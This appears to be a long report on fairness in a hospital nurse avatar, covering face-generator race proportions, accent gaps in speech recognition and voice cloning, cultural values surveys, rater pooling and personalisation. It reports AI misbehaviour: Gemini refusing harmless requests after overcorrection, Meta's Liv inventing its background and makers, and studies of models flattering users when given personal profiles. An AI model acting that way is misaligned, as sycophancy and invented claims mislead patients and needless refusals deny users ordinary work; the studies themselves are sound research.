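Whether a generator is skewed depends on the target distribution. Suppose 70% of its faces are White and 10% belong to each of three other groups. Against an equal target of 25% each, the differences are 45, 15, 15 and 15 points. Half their sum gives a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.45, meaning that 45 of every 100 faces would have to change group to match the target. Against the world's population, where White people make up about 11% and the other groups all exceed 10%, the TVD is 0.59. Against the population of a town with the same 70, 10, 10 and 10 split as the generator, it is zero.

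A hospital might prefer the local target because its patients may like to see staff who resemble the people around them. Wei and colleagues found that FLUX and SANA appeared less racially biased when compared with American and European populations than with the world's. But a local target barely penalizes a generator for leaving out a small minority. If 3% of the patients are Black, a generator that never shows a Black face is off by only 0.03. The world target avoids this, and it's a reasonable default when someone types "a person" into a tool used worldwide, though it would give a clinic in Lagos mostly faces from other continents. Equal proportions match no real population, but they suit a test of misrendering, which needs enough people in each group for a reliable estimate.

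None of the three targets makes much sense for the hospital's purchase. It needs perhaps six nurse avatars, so a group with a 3% share would get less than one. The hospital would do better to choose the six deliberately, show them to patients from different groups and let each patient pick. The target matters for whoever builds the generator, and they should combine TVD with a minimum for each group, including combinations such as older Asian women.

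### How far to trust the labels

All these proportions depend on a program that assigns race to a face. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) holds that nobody can determine race reliably from an image, and instead uses skin tone, which it acknowledges is an imperfect substitute. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) points out, however, that automatic readings of skin tone vary with the light, the camera and the pose, and that the perceived race of a face can sway human raters.

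It's better to ask real people their race or ethnicity, but there is nobody to ask about a generated face, so its label can only record how the face looks to others. This is worth measuring because patients will go by the same thing, but some groups don't have a single look. FairFace reached 90% accuracy for race on the Chicago photographs but did much worse on Indian and Latino faces, so Wei and colleagues merged these with Middle Eastern ones. Nineteen raters identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused the merged groups with one another. The audit therefore can't detect whether a model leaves out Indian faces altogether, even though there are more than a billion Indians.

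Errors also do the most harm where a group is rare. Say that 2% of a model's faces look Black, that the classifier recognises 95% of them, and that it wrongly applies the label to 2% of all the others. The measured share is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.9%, nearly double the truth. If the error rates are known, one can work backwards:

true share = (measured share − false-label rate) / (recognition rate − false-label rate)

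Here it gives (0.0386 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 0.02. Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on faces generated from prompts that specified race, age and gender, and found that it confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time, whichever emotion the prompt named. Errors of that size can't produce a jump from 49% White to 81%, but they could matter for a difference of one or two percentage points.

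### Repair by data, by training or by prompt

Better data addresses the cause of the bias, but only the developer can supply it, and it has to be new. Showing a model the nine African American scans in *WildCap*'s library four times as often would balance the numbers but add no new faces. Wei and colleagues take Wan2.1 as evidence that current designs can come much closer to the proportions of the world's population without any special technique, though the audit doesn't establish what data Wan2.1 was trained on.

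Repair by training changes what the model learns from the data it has. Zeng and Kalantari's correction for misrendering is an example, and it works by removing a false link between skin and light. To correct proportions, a developer could generate a batch of faces, label them with a classifier and penalise the distance from the target. The model would also learn the classifier's mistakes, and it would have to learn which requests the target applies to.

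A deployer with no access to the model can still change the prompt. Software can draw an ethnic group, age and gender from the chosen target and add them to any request that doesn't specify them. This change is quick to make and easy to reverse. It should also be more reliable when the user asks for an emotion, because the prompt already specifies the group. When Wei and colleagues named the group in the prompt to check their classifier, the results mostly matched the request. The weakness is that the software has to recognise which requests leave these attributes unspecified.

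Google's correction to Gemini didn't make that distinction. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then responsible, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

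The original problem was real, and the audit of eight models shows that it persists. Google mistakenly applied a sensible default for "a person" to requests that already established who the people were. An auditor who measured only TVD against the world's population might have counted the images of soldiers as an improvement. A test of any such correction therefore needs two sets of prompts: open ones, where the proportions should approach the target, and closed ones, with a historical setting, a named group or a real person, where the correction should change nothing.

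The nurse's avatar belongs in the closed set. If the hospital uses an image editor to give her portrait a plainer background, a hidden instruction to vary the people could alter her face or skin. Comparing ΔE and ITA before and after the edit would catch a change of colour. The nurse should also see the result before any patient does.

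## Making speech, gesture and stated values fair across cultures

An avatar that renders every face correctly can still serve some patients worse than others. Its speech recognition may make errors on their accents, its voice may sound foreign to them, and its language model may respond as if their families worked like American ones. These faults arise in different parts of the system, so a hospital has to test for each one separately.

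### Mishearing by language and accent

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An average over several languages can hide a very bad result in one of them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, gives Google's Gemini the lowest average error excluding Urdu, 11.8%. On Urdu alone, Gemini's error was 51.8%, compared with 19.7% for GPT-Live. Including Urdu raises Gemini's average to 15.4%, and its differences from four other systems are then small enough to be due to chance. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar but use different scripts, so some of Gemini's Urdu errors could be correct words in the wrong script. Such errors would matter less in an avatar, because its language model can probably read both scripts.

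Larger speech recognition models don't reliably narrow the accuracy gap between accents. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) measures such gaps by dividing the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served one. For Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, the ratio between ethnic groups fell from 4.04 in the small version to 3.13 in large-v3, but the ratio between accents rose from 3.23 to 5.34. The rise came from Indian-accented speech, where large-v3 inserted words the speaker hadn't said. In a hospital, an invented word can be worse than a missing one, because the sentence looks complete and nobody thinks to ask the speaker again.

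The measured gap between groups also depends on the test recordings. In the same work, the latest generation of recognisers made 1.5 to 2.4 times as many errors on men as on women in one collection, while in another the gap never exceeded 12%. A hospital therefore needs to test recognisers on recordings of its own patients, made on its own wards with their permission.

Some recognisers also use the speaker's face. In the tests with lip-synced faces described earlier, the differences between faces could have arisen because the avatar software drew some mouths badly. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* also paired the audio with still faces, which removes that explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors still varied with the face. The largest gap between groups was more than twice as big for Indian-accented speech as for American speech. The largest of many gaps is bound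 to be above zero, so chance may explain part of it. The hospital can avoid the problem by giving the recogniser only the sound.

Error rates also leave out people who stop using the system. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 English speakers with a range of accents for *It's not a representation of me*. One had asked a voice assistant for a timer and got a web search until switching from an Indian accent to an American one. Another had stopped using a voice assistant. The nurse avatar should repeat drug names and numbers back to every patient before it answers, and the tablet should always show a button that calls a human interpreter.

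### Accents that disappear from the voice

Michel and colleagues also played ready-made voices from two services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, to 250 people. Each person heard only voices whose advertised accent matched their own. The table shows how often listeners agreed that a voice had its advertised accent.

| Advertised accent | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
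| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

ElevenLabs's ready-made voices scored about 0.3 points higher than Speechify's for quality on a five-point scale, but many listeners took them for American or British. A vendor that reports only a quality score can therefore look good by removing the accent. Results for ready-made voices also don't carry over to clones. When the team cloned recordings of real speakers, listeners judged that ElevenLabs reproduced the accent better than Speechify, by 78.5% to 69%. These tests date from about 2024, and the services may well have improved since.

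Automatic scores can fail to show that a cloned voice has a weaker accent than the original. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They scored the clones with five networks that turn a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers, with similar lists for clips of the same speaker. For each speaker, they took the average distance between original and clone, then subtracted the average distance between the original clips.

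With one of the networks, the distance from original to clone was 0.416 for standard speakers and 0.491 for accented ones. But the accented speakers' own recordings also differed more from each other, and after subtracting this variation, the distances were 0.079 and 0.074. By this measure, cloning changed both groups' voices by about the same amount. However, the 67 listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals than those of standard speakers, at least for two of the three systems. They also found clones easier to understand than originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers.

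"Easier" means easier for outsiders, because Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect regions. People from those regions might find the original recordings perfectly clear. The two groups of recordings also came from different collections, which could account for some of the difference.

People disagree about whether flattening an accent is a fault. Some of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed considered using their voice clones for presentations and aspired to the clones' polished, diluted accent. An Indian participant avoided the only Indian accent a voice assistant offered because it sometimes felt like mockery. If the nurse has a strong regional accent, the hospital should play her the clone and let her decide whether it is still her voice. She may accept a clearer voice for her patients' sake.

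There is no original Arabic voice to copy, so the hospital has to choose her accent. Modern Standard Arabic is used in news and official documents across the Arab world, but people speak regional varieties at home, and a patient with little schooling may struggle to understand the formal language. The tablet could play short samples of two or three voices and let the patient choose.

### Lip movement

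Lip movement seems to have been measured by language much less often than accent has. A motion model trained mostly on English has few examples of other languages' sounds, but how much this harms the animation depends on how visible those sounds are. Speakers make the Arabic consonant ʿayn in the throat, so a wrong mouth shape hardly shows. The French "u" needs tightly rounded lips, so an avatar whose lips stay spread looks badly dubbed.

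English, Spanish and Arabic all require closed lips for "m", so a tester could count how often the avatar's lips close on that sound and compare this with video of native speakers. The same video would also show finer differences, such as Spanish speakers usually leaving their lips slightly apart for a "b" between vowels. An avatar that closes them every time would look faintly foreign. SyncNet, the network behind the usual lip-sync score, was trained on British television, so a developer should check its scores against the judgments of Arabic-speaking viewers before relying on it. Lip-sync errors would most affect patients who are hard of hearing, because they depend on lip-reading.

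### Signs, gaze, distance and smiles

A thumbs-up means approval in the United States but can be an insult in Iran. In Greece, Turkey and parts of the Levant, people can say no by tipping the head back, often with raised eyebrows and a click of the tongue. AVTR-1 moves only the head and face, so the hospital doesn't have to check hand gestures, but the motion model could tip the nurse's head back while her voice confirms that a tablet is safe with food. A system that uses the camera could also misread the patient's gesture for no as a yes.

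Steady eye contact suggests honesty to many Americans but can seem aggressive in Japan, and some devout Muslims lower their eyes before someone of the opposite sex. How close people like strangers to stand also varies between countries. On a tablet, a larger face seems closer, so a wider shot is a simple precaution. Russians customarily smile mainly at people they know, so an avatar that smiles broadly throughout may strike a Russian patient as insincere. These are tendencies, and a patient who has lived in Chicago for 30 years may share none of them.

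Existing datasets cover only part of this. BEAT, released in 2022 for training gesture models, contains 76 hours of recorded movement from 30 speakers in English, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, but none in Arabic. MC-SIGNS, from 2025, catalogues gestures that may offend. It labels 288 of the 2,125 possible combinations of 25 gestures and 85 countries, or about 14%, so a gesture's absence from the list doesn't mean it is safe. Neither dataset records how viewers from different cultures react to a long smile or a steady gaze. The hospital needs to know this about a talking head, so it would have to show clips to its own patients.

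### Comparing a model's values with a survey

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. To compare a language model with them, researchers give it the same questions and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

On a four-point question, an answer of 2 becomes 0.33. If a country's average is 0.70, the gap is 0.37. The distance between the model and the country is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps over all the questions.

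Early studies found that models' answers resembled those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. GPT's answers also matched people's less well the further a country was culturally from the United States. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports instead that the models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the human answers. A country whose people hold middling views will then look well represented even if the model has learned nothing about it, so the evaluation also takes into account how far a model's answers for each country differ from the global average.

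In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' survey answers are stable enough to compare. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its words. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a 0-to-1 scale, which was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data.

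Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country didn't work well either. On average, the gap between its answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. Optimising the prompt on real survey answers cut this ratio to 1.94. On these averages, answers from another country would still predict a country's opinions better than the model's answers would.

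Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model ranked the countries when it had four options and none was neutral. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

Models may still have a consistent cultural lean, but researchers have to show that it persists when questions are reworded. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by asking each question in eight versions and averaging the answers. It also places the questions in a setting, such as healthcare, and asks which of 56 values an AI assistant should follow there. The best model's agreement with people reached an F1 score of only 0.529, where 1 is perfect. But the comparison uses only 112 people across 28 combinations of country and setting, or about four for each, and none of the seven countries has Spanish or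 Arabic as its main language.

The hospital needs to know what its avatar does when a daughter asks it to hide a diagnosis from her mother, much more than whether the model's answers match Egyptian views on national security. Bilingual clinicians could write 50 such situations and test the avatar on each in all three languages, with several wordings per language. A difference between languages would count only if it were larger than the differences between wordings in the same language.

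### How a pool of raters decides whose taste wins

Preference tuning can also impose one culture's taste. Suppose 80% of the raters come from a group in which 60% prefer the broader of two smiles, and 20% come from a group in which 30% do. The pooled preference is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

The broader smile wins with 54%, so the avatar learns to show it to everyone, including the smaller group, 70% of whom like it less. The result would change only if the smaller group made up more than a third of the pool.

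Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, a 54% preference means that the broader smile scores 0.16 points higher. Suppose the model showed each smile half the time before tuning. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the best tuned model shows the broader smile 54% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it does so 83% of the time. Bonuses for agreeing with a company's reviewers, like those HeyGen pays, worsen the problem because a rater from the smaller group earns more by guessing the reviewers' taste than by reporting her own.

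The pooled result is reasonable because it displeases the fewest people. The broader smile would disappoint 46% of people overall, compared with 54% for the restrained one. But the broader smile disappoints 70% of the smaller group, while the restrained one disappoints at most 60% of either group, so a rule that protects whichever group fares worst would choose the restrained smile. Somebody at the hospital should choose deliberately between these rules.

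The pool of raters should at least resemble the patients. If half the patients belong to the smaller group, the broader smile loses with 45% once the ratings are weighted to match.

### Four remedies

Suppose the patients divide 80 to 20, as the raters did, and have the same tastes.

| Approach | Patients shown the smile they like less |
|---|---|
| One model, pooled ratings | 46% |
| A smile for each group, with every patient placed correctly | 38% |
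| A smile for each language, when half the smaller group uses English | 42% |
| Asking each patient | Close to 0%, if everyone answers |

A separate model for each group offers the most freedom, since everything from lip movement to the timing of nods can differ. But each model needs its own full set of ratings and its own round of safety tests. The largest group would probably get the best model.

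Settings by locale take less work. The hospital keeps one model and changes a few controls, such as the breadth of the smile or the form of address, according to language or region. Staff can inspect these settings and correct them in minutes. Their weakness is that people who share a language can differ in culture. Arabic speakers, for example, include Moroccan Muslims, Lebanese Christians and people with no religion.

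Recording ratings separately for each group doesn't change the avatar by itself, but it lets the hospital reweight the ratings or set a minimum for each group. It requires raters to disclose their background, and estimates from small groups are imprecise. If 30 of 100 raters prefer the broader smile, the true share could easily be between 21% and 39%.

Asking the patient gives the best information about her, but someone who is ill won't want to fill in a questionnaire about how much an avatar should smile. The hospital would probably do best with one model, separate ratings for each group, a fairly restrained default and a simple way for patients to change it. The content of the warnings should be the same in every language.

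### Meta's character Liv

In 2023 Meta launched 28 AI characters with their own profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One was Liv, whose profile described her as a "proud Black queer momma" of two. The characters attracted little interest until December 2024, when a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then started talking to the characters from 2023.

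Karen Attiah, a Black columnist, published her conversation with Liv in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). The conversation opened with an invitation to "spill the tea". When Attiah asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage, Liv listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah called this digital blackface. Liv also described its background differently to different users. It told Attiah that it had a Black father and a white mother, but told another journalist, Parker Molloy, that it had grown up in an Italian American home.

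Liv's replies also described its makers as a team of twelve with no Black members. The replies are poor evidence because language models invent such details, and Attiah warned her readers not to take them as fact. Replies from another character, Grandpa Brian, described an African American consultant among its makers. Ma (2025) reports in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* that Meta did not respond when CNN asked whether Brian's story was credible. So it's unclear who designed Liv. The criticism that Meta portrayed Black women without their participation rests mainly on the portrayal itself and the lack of any sign that the company asked them.

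Meta removed the characters on 3 January 2025. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), the company attributed the removal to a bug that prevented users from blocking them. The bug was a real fault, but fixing it would not have changed Liv's character.

The consent checks described earlier wouldn't have helped, because Liv copied no particular person. Black queer women in general had a claim, and nobody can give consent for the whole group. Meta could still have paid several of them to help write the character and given them the power to reject it. A single consultant without that power might have removed the mention of fried chicken but could not have stopped the launch.

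### Cultural fit without stereotypes

Giving a model an ethnic identity in a prompt can lead to stereotyped answers. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 300 invented identities each, specifying only race, gender, age and income, and had them fill in questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. In all three models, Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher on submissiveness than otherwise identical white men, on a scale from 16 to 80. The aggression results varied by model. In Ministral-14B, Indigenous men scored 32.5 points above white men on a scale from 29 to 145, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference.

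Questionnaire answers may not predict how a model behaves in conversation, and the objection about wording applies here too. But the result is reason enough not to use a prompt to make the nurse "an Arab nurse".

Giving everyone the same avatar isn't neutral either, because its manner will usually come from the majority culture. It can also leave some patients without practical information they need. For example, discharge instructions for a patient who fasts during Ramadan are incomplete if the avatar never discusses whether she can move her midday tablet to another time.

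Users want avatars that fit their culture without overplaying it. Wang and colleagues had 12 users of AI companions try two chatbots, one told to bring up its assigned race and one told to have no race. Nearly all preferred the second, though one of them missed having any cultural alignment and wanted a subtler form of it. Some even thought the chatbot without a race better portrayed the race they had selected. The group was tiny, but this suggests that people can read a culture into an avatar that has none, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the portrayal is faithful.

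The nurse avatar can avoid much of the conflict by asking patients about their needs instead of guessing them from origin. It can ask every patient whether they will go without food or drink at any time in the coming weeks, who should hear the instructions with them, and how they would like to be addressed. The Arabic-speaking patient whose family would prefer the son to listen first can then say so, without the avatar suggesting it to someone who would find it insulting. The question about food also helps a Catholic who fasts or a man preparing for a colonoscopy.

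The avatar should also keep the same identity in every language. In Arabic, it should explain that it is a digital version of an English-speaking nurse with a synthetic Arabic voice, and it should not claim a childhood in Cairo. It should put every yes and no into words, in case a patient misunderstands a nod or a shake of the head.

Arabic- and Spanish-speaking patients should review the avatar before release, along with the hospital's interpreters, who know where misunderstandings usually arise. The hospital should pay all these reviewers and let them block the release. After release, staff can ask a sample of patients in each language to repeat the warning signs in their own words. If the Arabic speakers remember fewer signs than the other patients, the hospital should send an interpreter to their bedsides until they remember as many, even if they like the avatar.

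## Fitting the avatar to one person's values

An avatar of a real nurse has to suit both the nurse and the patient who uses it. It should explain things in a way that fits the patient's needs and values, but it has the nurse's face and voice, so it shouldn't express opinions the nurse doesn't hold. Developers call both tasks personalisation, although they need different data. A developer has to learn how the patient wants to hear things, and also predict what the nurse would say, whether or not the patient likes it.

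Suppose a patient who trusts herbal remedies asks the avatar whether the nurse takes them too. A system fitted to the patient would probably say yes, while one fitted to the nurse would give her own opinion, provided someone had asked her for it. The approved medical text, rather than either person's opinion, should determine what the avatar says about whether a remedy is safe with a blood thinner. It is reasonable to let the patient's preferences govern how the avatar talks and the nurse's own views govern anything it says about her.

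### Learning what a patient wants

A developer can ask the patient for her preferences, have her rate replies, or infer what she likes from earlier conversations.

Stated settings are quick, and the patient can inspect and change them. But people don't always choose what they say they want. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity in a language model's replies. They then had the same people talk to several models and explain their choices by rating the same qualities. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though the team notes that the task's design may have contributed. A patient who says she wants all the facts may well prefer a short reply when she's in pain.

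Ratings can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words, but a system needs a fair number of ratings. Someone who has a single ten-minute conversation with a discharge avatar won't supply enough.

Using conversation history takes no effort from the patient, but people are less comfortable with it than with giving deliberate input. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people how acceptable they found six ways of personalising a model. Methods that rely on deliberate input, such as ratings, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Participants objected most to the use of physiological responses and psychological characteristics. This matters for avatars because a system with a camera could easily start guessing a patient's personality from her face.

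For the hospital, it is probably enough to let the patient choose a few settings, such as how long the replies are, how the avatar addresses her, and whether it gives risks as numbers or in words.

### Ranking replies within fixed limits

A simple way to use these preferences is to have the language model write several replies, discard any that break a limit, and rank the rest by

total = G + w × P

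G is a general score, for example from a reward model trained on many people's choices. P measures how well the reply suits this patient, and w sets how much her preferences count. Suppose w is 0.5 and the patient has asked for brief, encouraging answers.

| Reply | G | P | Total | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every warning sign, in full detail | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| B: every warning sign, in short sentences, with what to do | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | Yes |
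| C: warm reassurance, no warning signs | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.10 | No |

C has the highest total, but the hospital requires every patient to hear the warning signs, so the avatar uses B.

Reducing w wouldn't replace the limit. Without the limit, the patient would get C at any weight above 0.25 and A at any weight below it, so no weight would give her B, the reply that both suits her and keeps her safe. The limit makes it possible to give her preferences a lot of weight.

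C's fault is an omission, so to check the limit, software has to compare each reply with the list of warning signs for this patient. If no reply passes, the avatar should read out the approved text unchanged.

A competent adult can refuse medical information, but she should do so in a conversation with a clinician, who can judge whether she understands what she is turning down. The limit applies only to what the avatar may leave out on its own, so it does not force the information on her.

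### What PRISM and Community Alignment found

Both G and P depend on data about what people prefer. The two large public sources are PRISM and Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected Community Alignment at Meta (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
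| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

PRISM's participants wrote their own opening messages in late 2023, often about values or controversial subjects, and saw replies from up to four of 21 models. Their taste in models depended on who they were. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, while Mistral 7B rose seven among people in Africa. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everybody. That seems right, but 45% is far above the 25% expected by chance, so people's tastes overlap a good deal.

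PRISM also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than one chosen by 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white Americans worse.

Zhang and colleagues studied the replies people get to choose from. In a separate survey, they showed 15,000 people in the same five countries replies expressing different values. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort, and another might say that healing takes time. Preferences varied widely within each country. The team then had 21 language models answer the same requests. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, and they covered only 41% of people's preferences.

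This is a problem for any preference tuning, because raters can't choose a reply they aren't shown. When a model produced four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When the team asked for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt, the share rose to 60%. Models tuned on the more varied sets moved towards the intended values in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model, whereas models tuned on ordinary sets hardly moved. A language model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

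Neither dataset is much use for the hospital's Arabic- or Spanish-speaking patients, but the lesson about choices still applies. If the hospital asks patients to compare replies, clinicians should first write some that differ in substance. In one, for instance, the avatar could speak to the patient alone, and in another it could suggest that she listen with her family.

### How much one person's data adds

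The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* had all taken part in PRISM two years earlier, so the researchers already had their ratings. This time, the participants tested four versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, without knowing which was which.

One version was the ordinary model. Another had gone through DPO on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. A third learned from individual ratings. It gives each person ten learned vectors, which go in front of her message as if they were ten extra words. Training uses each comparison twice:

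loss = α × L(her vectors) + (1 − α) × L(generic vectors)

L is the DPO loss, and α, a number between 0 and 1, balances fitting the individual against fitting people in general. New users get the generic vectors. The fourth version used a description of the person in its prompt, without any new training.

| Version | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
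| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

On a rating scale of 0 to 100, individual data added about 1.5 points to what the pooled data had achieved. Most of the benefit came from tuning on a varied group of people. The data's age of two years probably doesn't explain why the extra gain was small, since 92% of participants agreed, when shown the preferences they had written down in 2023, that these still held.

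The poor result for prompting matters to deployers because most of them can change only the prompt. Reply length may help explain it, since the prompted versions wrote the shortest replies and participants liked longer ones. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and simple prompts, and warn that prompting probably works better with the strongest commercial systems. Still, adding a patient's age and occupation to the prompt might make the avatar suit her less well than leaving them out, so a hospital shouldn't assume it will help.

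### The case for bounded personalisation

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue for fitting models to individuals within bounds. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, but the feedback that shapes them has often come from fewer than 100 people following a developer's guidelines. Any single set of defaults will therefore serve some users badly. Adapting the model to each person would give more users a say.

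The same features tend to produce both the benefits and the risks. The table below applies the paper's main benefit-risk pairs to the hospital.

| Benefit | Related risk | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the user time | Setting it up takes effort | A sick woman has to fill in a form |
| Gives more useful answers | People rely on it too much | She stops reading the leaflet or asking staff |
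| Respects her values | Reinforces her biases | She distrusts a drug and hears only its side effects |
| Gives her control | Sorts people into types | The avatar assumes from her surname that she fasts |
| Responds with empathy | People treat it as human | She confides something she would tell only a nurse |

Privacy is a further risk, since the avatar can't adapt to a patient without data about her. Society also faces risks, such as political polarisation and more convincing fraud. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, and in 2024 there was little evidence on which to base an estimate.

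Its proposed solution has three levels. The law forbids some output, each organisation sets its own limits within the law, and users can adjust whatever remains. No level may override the one above it. In the hospital, a patient might control the length and tone of replies but not whether she hears the warning signs. An avatar also needs a level for the person it depicts, which the paper doesn't include because a chatbot depicts no one. The nurse's terms should bind both the patient and the hospital. If the nurse has refused to let her avatar flirt, the patient should not be able to turn flirting on.

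The middle level is the weak point because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, an organisation may set its limits according to its profits. A company that sells companion avatars has less reason than a hospital to stop its avatars from agreeing with everything a user says.

### Whether personal context makes models flatter people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user when it should correct or challenge her. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models do this more when they have information about the user. The tests used text chatbots, so the size of the effect in avatars is unknown.

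For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 American students. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that summarized the student based on those conversations.

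| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The full conversations had an effect of 2 to 12 points on the first three models, much less than the profile. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the instruction may have had more effect than the facts about the student. But conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 25 points, and even unrelated conversations with nothing about the student raised it by 15.

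Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. They labelled the validity of each claim in advance, so that agreeing with a user who was right didn't count against the model. A one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the match with the user matters, not just the extra text.

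The figures of 45 and 7 points come from tests that measured different things, so they need not conflict. Jain and colleagues used only personal dilemmas in which other people had judged the user to be at fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used factual claims and other kinds of statement, and they included newer models, some of which rarely agreed inappropriately, with or without a profile. Together, the results suggest that personal context usually makes models more flattering, and that some developers have largely prevented this. The hospital should therefore test the model it plans to use.

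The profile raised inappropriate agreement just as much on high-stakes claims as on medium-stakes ones. Without any profile, models gave in 34% of the time to users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open users. Both findings should worry a hospital, because a patient who insists that she feels fine and will stop her tablets needs a firm answer.

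Training can add to the problem. In *PRISM-X*, both tuned versions flattered people more than the others did, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated flattering replies higher even after the analysis controlled for length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues are less inclined to blame human raters. In three datasets, they found people preferred the more agreeable reply slightly more often, but much of that preference occurred where agreement was justified. In Community Alignment, the preference almost vanished.

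Researchers found that the instructions developers give to automated judges can also lead a model to agree inappropriately. When they asked a language model to write marking criteria for "social harmony", it produced one that rewards replies which "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They chose 20 values likely to encourage such agreement and tuned a small model on criteria for each. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite value. The effect was small, and values picked at random could raise or lower the rate. But a hospital that wants its avatar to be "supportive" should specify that supporting a patient includes telling her when she's mistaken.

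The hospital could also keep the patient's profile out of the medical answer. One call to the language model would write the answer from the question, her prescriptions and the approved text, and another would adjust the wording to her preferences. Software would then check that the rewording had kept the doses and warnings. These extra steps delay the reply, and an avatar has to respond quickly, so it may be better to prepare several wordings of the common answers in advance. Before release, the hospital could run a simpler test by asking the same drug question with 20 different patient profiles that have no medical bearing on it and checking whether the advice changes.

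### How well copies predict a person's answers

An avatar that speaks for the nurse poses a different problem, because a listener's approval doesn't show that the avatar represents her accurately. Researchers have tried to build copies of individuals by giving a language model a lot of information about each person.

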